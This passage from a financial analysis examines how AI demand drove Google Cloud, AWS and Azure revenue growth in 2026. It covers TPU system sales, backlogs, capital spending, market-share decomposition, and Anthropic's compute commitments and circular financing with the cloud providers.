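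Use of Google's own Gemini models also grew quickly. By October 2026, outside developers and companies were sending and receiving nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) per minute, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Alphabet's earnings call. That was 40% more than in the previous quarter and over four times as much as a year earlier. Revenue may have grown more slowly, because prices per token vary and often fall. Kurian said that customers who were already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, a year earlier had since more than quadrupled their spending, but he did not give the starting amount.

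Kurian also argued that Gemini increases sales of ordinary cloud services, because customers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) need processors, storage and databases too. Neither Google nor Microsoft has measured this effect.

#### Selling chips instead of renting them

Google delivered its first TPU systems, which combine its chips with networking and software, to customers' data centres in the June 2026 quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google first counted chip sales to outside customers in cloud revenue that quarter. By October Kurian was calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth, but gave no amount.

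TPU system sales would not have to be very large to affect Google Cloud's growth rate. Each $1 billion sold in the September quarter added 6.6 points, because revenue a year earlier was only $15.2 billion. About $3 billion of extra sales would account for the whole increase in growth from 82% to 103%. Kurian said that growth without TPU systems was "very, very strong", which could describe either 80% or 100%.

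Alphabet records revenue when control of a product passes to the customer, so it should book most of the price of a TPU system it sells at or soon after delivery. If Google sells a system for $12 million, nearly all of that can appear in one quarter, whereas renting out the same system for $1 million a quarter would take three years to bring in the same amount. Revenue from software or support that comes with a sale may still be spread over time, and Alphabet has not published the split.

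Chip sales can therefore raise growth sharply for a year and then make growth harder the next year, because it is measured from a higher base. Google expects to record most of its currently contracted TPU revenue in 2027. According to Kurian, it is already buying components and building inventory, all for signed orders.

#### Backlog and profit

Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to over $460 billion, and reached $514 billion in June and $561 billion in September. Most of it is cloud contracts, but it also includes TPU orders. Alphabet expects slightly more than 55% to become revenue within 24 months. That is about $309 billion, or an average of $154 billion a year, well above the September run rate of $123 billion even without new contracts. Meeting that forecast depends on Google building the capacity in time, and Pichai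 said in October that the company was still working to bring more online.

Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion over the year, and from 23.7% of revenue to 36.2%. It kept about 48 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating profit, the same as between early 2024 and early 2025. AI had become the main source of growth between those two periods, so this is evidence against the idea that AI sales are much less profitable for Google Cloud than sales of its older services. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the cost of recently installed machines will continue to appear in the accounts for years.

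### AWS goes from 20% to 39%

AWS's year-on-year revenue gain rose from $5.5 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $13.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The end of optimisation cannot explain a change of that size two years after AWS's growth had reached its low point.

Bedrock, which sells access to other companies' models, is one likely cause of AWS's faster growth. Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown almost 17-fold in a year and that Fortune 500 companies' spending on it had grown nearly sevenfold. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and predicted that it could become as big as EC2, AWS's core virtual-machine service. By then Bedrock also offered OpenAI's GPT-6 models alongside Anthropic's Claude, so Microsoft had lost much of the advantage that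 OpenAI's models gave it in 2023.

Jassy also said that inference brought in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, even though large companies were at a very early stage of using it widely. If both statements are right, much of the inference revenue probably came from AI developers running their own services on AWS, most likely Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic's commitments are big enough to affect AWS. In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus. Citing it, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed at least $389.9 billion to computing from suppliers including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI. Microsoft's share is at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines. This leaves $345 billion for the other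 suppliers. Herrera does not break this down by supplier, but Amazon remains Anthropic's main training partner.

OpenAI has also become an AWS customer. Amazon's announcement listed it among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the September quarter but gave no price or length for the contract. AWS's total backlog was $578 billion, more than double the year before and equal to about three years of revenue at the current rate.

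Much of the new AI work runs on Trainium, Amazon's custom AI chip, but Trainium's revenue is unclear. 鲍 reports that customers' combined commitments to Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year. That figure covers more than AI, because Graviton is an ordinary processor, and commitments are not yet revenue. Unlike Google, Amazon still only rents out its AI chips. Jassy plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, which could add hardware sales to AWS's growth.

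Capacity limited AWS as well. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 570,000 a quarter, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as it arrived. He described contracts running into 2029 for blocks of capacity ranging from hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts. As with Azure, some of AWS's acceleration must reflect how quickly Amazon added capacity.

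AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, or from about 35% of revenue to 39%. Garman and Jassy both forecast that AWS will grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028, which would nearly double its annual revenue in two years. The backlog gives the forecast some support, but AWS has to find the chips and electricity to fulfil it. Garman and Jassy also have the most reason to make such a forecast, and they made it while investors were questioning Amazon's spending.

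### What the growth cost

In the September 2026 quarter, capital spending was $75.9 billion at Amazon, $51.4 billion at Alphabet and $45.2 billion at Microsoft. The total of $172.5 billion exceeded the three cloud businesses' combined revenue of $109.9 billion. Not all of the spending was for cloud customers, because Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites, and Alphabet and Microsoft also need data centres for their own products.

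Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and Alphabet expects $195 billion to $205 billion. Microsoft forecasts about $175 billion, but that excludes some future leases that would have counted as capital spending before the company changed an accounting assumption about its buildings in July.

Spending on servers reduces cash flow sooner than profit, because a company pays for its servers up front. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, although AWS was more profitable than ever. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter. A European fine of $5.2 billion and spending on TPU systems that Google had sold but not yet delivered lowered that figure.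 Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $19.6 billion in the June quarter.

Getting capacity quickly can also cost more. Alphabet warned that it would use more computing from other companies in the last quarter of 2026, which would lower Google Cloud's margin. Jassy estimated that relying on such suppliers reduces operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing data centres long term. He was promoting Amazon's own approach, so his figure is best read as an upper estimate.

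The cost shows in Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, which fell from 69% in March 2025 to 68% that September, according to VectorShift, and to 65% in June 2026. Four points of that last quarter's $59.3 billion revenue is about $2.4 billion. Hood blamed AI infrastructure, heavier use of AI products and Azure's growing share of revenue. Azure earns a lower gross margin than Office software, so its growing share would have lowered the combined margin somewhat even if neither business had become less profitable.

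## Did AI enlarge the market or move share among the leaders?

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, growth in the cloud market affected the three leaders' revenue more than changes in their shares did. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Customers spent $168 billion in the later quarter, up 55% from about $108 billion a year earlier. AWS's share fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%.

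Synergy counts rented machines and storage, platforms such as managed databases, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. It treats office software as a separate market, so its Google figure should leave out Workspace.

The table adds earlier estimates from three Synergy Research Group publications: *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) for 2021, *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) for 2024 and *Cloud Market Share Trends* for the third quarter of 2025. The next two rows come from TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* and Petri's *Generative AI Fuels Cloud Market Growth as Revenue Reaches $143 Billion*.

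| Quarter | Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2021 | $45bn | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | $84bn | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $107bn (later about $108bn) | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $119bn | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $143bn | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% |

Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023) implies a market of about $57 billion in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. AWS's reported sales were 36% of that market, but its share fell to 31% in the same quarter of 2025 and 27% in 2026. AWS was therefore already losing share before the surge of 2026. By the same calculation, Google Cloud's share rose from 12% to 14% and then 18%. These percentages are higher than Synergy's because they use all the revenue the companies report,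 but Synergy's shares moved in the same direction.

Small differences in the table mean little. In 2024 Synergy reclassified some Azure revenue as software, which lowered Microsoft's share, so its 20% for 2021 is not comparable with the later figures. The three shares Synergy published for the 2024 quarter add up to 64%, but a year later it put that total at 62%. Another research firm, Omdia, estimated shares of 32% for AWS, 22% for Azure and 11% for Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025). Its AWS figure is three points higher than Synergy's, which is as much as AWS's share fell over the following year.

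### Market growth and share, in dollars

A company's revenue can rise because the market grows or because its share of the market does. The two effects add up to the total change:

Revenue change = old share × market growth + change in share × new market size

| | Market growth | Change in share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% of $60bn = $17.4bn | −3 points of $168bn = −$5.0bn | $12.4bn |
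| Microsoft | 20% of $60bn = $12.0bn | −1 point = −$1.7bn | $10.3bn |
| Google | 13% of $60bn = $7.8bn | +3 points = $5.0bn | $12.8bn |
| All others | 38% of $60bn = $22.8bn | +1 point = $1.7bn | $24.5bn |

Even at Google, market growth accounts for about three-fifths of the gain. The share column is imprecise because Synergy rounds to whole percentage points. A three-point change could be between two and four points, worth $3.4 billion to $6.7 billion, and Microsoft's loss could be close to zero.

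The totals for AWS and Microsoft are close to their reported gains of $13.0 billion and $10.8 billion. Google Cloud's reported gain of $15.5 billion differs from its total by more than rounding can explain. Workspace probably explains some of the rest, and TPU systems may explain more if Synergy does not count chips that customers install in their own buildings.

AWS's share can fall without AWS losing any business. If a developer signs a contract with Google that no other provider had the machines to fill, the market grows and AWS's share falls. The minus $5.0 billion for AWS therefore does not measure money that customers moved elsewhere. While all three companies are short of capacity, their shares partly depend on how fast each installs machines.

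The calculation also doesn't show how much of the $60 billion AI caused, which depends on how fast the market would have grown without it. In the five quarters to September 2023, the market was $10 billion to $11 billion larger than a year earlier. Measured against that pace, about $50 billion of the latest gain would be extra, but the pace was unusually slow because customers were optimising their bills in 2023. IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy* reports growth of 24% in the third quarter of 2022, which on the 2025 market would be $26 billion and leave $34 billion extra. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, said at the time that growth would have been "well into the thirties" with stable exchange rates and a normal Chinese market. At 35%, the extra would be $22 billion.

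That last baseline is probably too high, since growth rates tend to fall as a market gets bigger and this one had nearly doubled since 2022. Revenue from rented GPUs, which is direct evidence of AI demand, was also growing by more than 200% a year in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. AI therefore probably caused more than half of the latest year's growth, though nobody has measured it.

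### Which clouds does AI favour?

In November 2024 Dinsdale argued that AI was helping the big providers as a group "to ride a wave", with new services bringing in revenue that paid for more investment. Synergy's market share figures were consistent with this at first. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, but it was back to 61% by the third quarter of 2026. AI demand was still lifting revenue at all three, but smaller providers were growing faster.

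Another view is that AI favours companies with their own chips and models. S&P Global (2026) wrote in March that the parents of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud were using both to set themselves apart in a market where Nvidia and AMD dominate chips and Anthropic and OpenAI dominate models. Google fits this view best. Outside developers want its TPUs, companies pay to use its Gemini models, and it was the only one of the three to gain share. AWS lost three points even though its Trainium chips have attracted very large commitments. Chips alone are evidently not enough to protect market share, although AWS might have lost more without them.

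If Garman is right that AI pulls ordinary work towards the cloud that already holds the data, AWS should have an advantage. There is some evidence of this pull. ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) quotes Jassy as saying that revenue from AWS's core computing and storage was growing at its fastest rate in several years. But ordinary services were also growing at AWS's rivals. At Microsoft, revenue from PostgreSQL, an ordinary database service, rose 55% in the June 2026 quarter, and the number of its customers who also used Microsoft's AI platform rose 80%. Kurian credited Google Cloud's growth to both AI and core services. AI seems to increase ordinary cloud spending wherever customers run it, and so far the increase at AWS has not been enough to protect its share.

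### Newcomers, and spending that may count twice

Providers outside the top three grew by about 60% in the year to September 2026, compared with 53% for the three combined. Oracle's share rose from 3% to 4%. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, appeared in Synergy's ranking for the first time with 3%, or about $5.0 billion. Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, each had 2%, or about $3.4 billion. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had been a little over $1.5 billion at the end of 2025. Dinsdale expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

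Anthropic is an odd entry on the list because it is also one of the cloud companies' largest customers. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays AWS $58 for the computing, the two companies report a total of $158 in revenue, although the bank spent only $100. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the September quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

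Double counting probably has little effect on Synergy's total. Synergy's estimate includes only $3.4 billion of Anthropic's $17.0 billion in revenue that quarter. The excluded revenue may include app subscriptions and sales through other companies' clouds. Even if the $3.4 billion were all double counted, removing it would lower the market's growth only from 55% to about 52%.

Renting between providers could matter more. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX's AI business, so much of SpaceX's new share may come from Anthropic. Microsoft also rents GPUs from other companies and sells the capacity through Azure. Unless Synergy subtracts these purchases, it can count revenue from the same machines twice, or three times if it includes Anthropic's sales.

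When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as its own revenue and treats the cloud company's cut, about 16%, as a marketing cost, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. Anthropic's reason is that it sets the price and delivers the service. If Amazon's accounts mirror this, AWS records only its fee and what Anthropic pays it for computing. Customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock could then grow much faster than AWS's revenue from it.

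### Dependence on a few buyers

On Microsoft's October 2026 earnings call, Nadella contrasted selling to a broad range of companies with having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He said the latter could produce a few quarters of growth, but "that's not a business". In *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Millward (2026) interpreted this as a criticism of rivals. Nadella added that Microsoft would still accept very large orders at the right price.

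OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion, or about a third, of Microsoft's $678 billion commercial backlog in June 2026. But Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that all of the backlog's growth that quarter came from customers other than frontier model companies.

She also said that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the fiscal year to June came from outside those companies. That figure is a poor guide to Azure, because Microsoft Cloud's $214 billion includes Microsoft 365, which sells mainly to ordinary businesses. Frontier model companies mostly need computing, so nearly all of their spending is probably on Azure. The remaining 10% or slightly more is at least $21 billion, about a fifth of Azure's revenue of roughly $106 billion. Their share of Azure's growth could be larger. If their spending had doubled during the year, the increase would account for about a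 third of the $31 billion that Azure added.

#### What Anthropic owes each cloud

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October and amended it a week later. The amended version sets out the minimum payments Anthropic owes each of the three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean calculated the yearly averages in the table. The last column shows each average divided by that cloud's September 2026 run rate.

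| | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Share of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | Apr 2026–Jul 2033 | $16.5bn | 13% |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026–Apr 2036 | $11.0bn | 6% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | Nov 2026–mid-2033 | $6.7bn | 5% |

Google is the most dependent on Anthropic by this measure. The table understates that dependence because it leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion Anthropic expects to pay for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, with Google among the suppliers. Amazon's $110 billion equals about 19% of AWS's backlog.

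The SpaceX contracts are much easier to cancel. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either side can end them on 90 days' notice after early 2027. The $389.9 billion that Herrera reported as Anthropic's minimum commitment equals the sum of the three cloud minimums in the original filing and the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, so Anthropic's firm commitment is smaller.

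Anthropic's minimum payments are spread over seven or ten years, so they don't show how much it is spending now. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion across all suppliers in the September 2026 quarter. AWS and Google Cloud's combined revenue that quarter was $28.5 billion higher than a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had paid the whole $9.9 billion to those two, and nothing to them a year earlier, its spending would account for only about a third of their growth.

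The real contribution was probably well below that. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came from short-term deals, and some of that presumably went to SpaceX. The other $4.9 billion is about a sixth of the two clouds' growth. But a supplier can record the sale of a TPU system immediately while the customer spreads the cost over several years, so Google's revenue from equipment for Anthropic could temporarily exceed Anthropic's recorded cost.

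### Circular financing

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and all three sell it computing services. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calls these relationships circular. A cloud company could increase its own revenue by funding a developer that spends the money on its cloud. The investor gets shares, which may be worth the price, but revenue earned this way is poor evidence of demand.

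Some of the terms encourage this circular spending. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, which it can delay if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google's condition is less circular because Anthropic has to find paying customers to meet it. Other suppliers also provide financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes financing from the chip company Broadcom that covers Anthropic's chip rent and adds the interest to the debt.

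The investments are nevertheless much smaller than the contracts. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Together with the further $15 billion, that could cover at most 30% of the $110 billion Anthropic owes AWS. Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI would cover about 6% of the backlog. The rest has to come from the developers' own sales, from lenders or from other investors.

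Anthropic's revenue now covers its computing costs, which it did not a year earlier. In the first half of 2025 the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so at least half of that money had to come from outside. In the first half of 2026 the cost was 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, made the same point when the prospectus came out. The short-term deals contributed to an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter, but revenue still exceeded computing costs by $7.1 billion.

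Investors' money has paid for little of the recent growth of AWS and Google Cloud through Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Over its history, it had therefore used only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers, an amount AWS and Google Cloud earn in less than two weeks. The remaining cash does make it easier for Anthropic to sign long contracts.

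The cloud companies also buy Anthropic's models for their own use and products, but the size of these purchases is unclear. Sales of Claude through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, though most of that presumably came from outside businesses rather than the cloud companies themselves. OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not yet published a prospectus.

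If developers pay their cloud bills from sales, cloud revenue depends on those sales continuing. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized September-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic cannot easily leave its suppliers, although its customers can leave at any time. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, the company reported a run rate of $81 billion in a later filing but warned that growth may slow. Its cash and short-term investments would cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate, so a fall in demand for Claude might take some time to reduce cloud providers' revenue.
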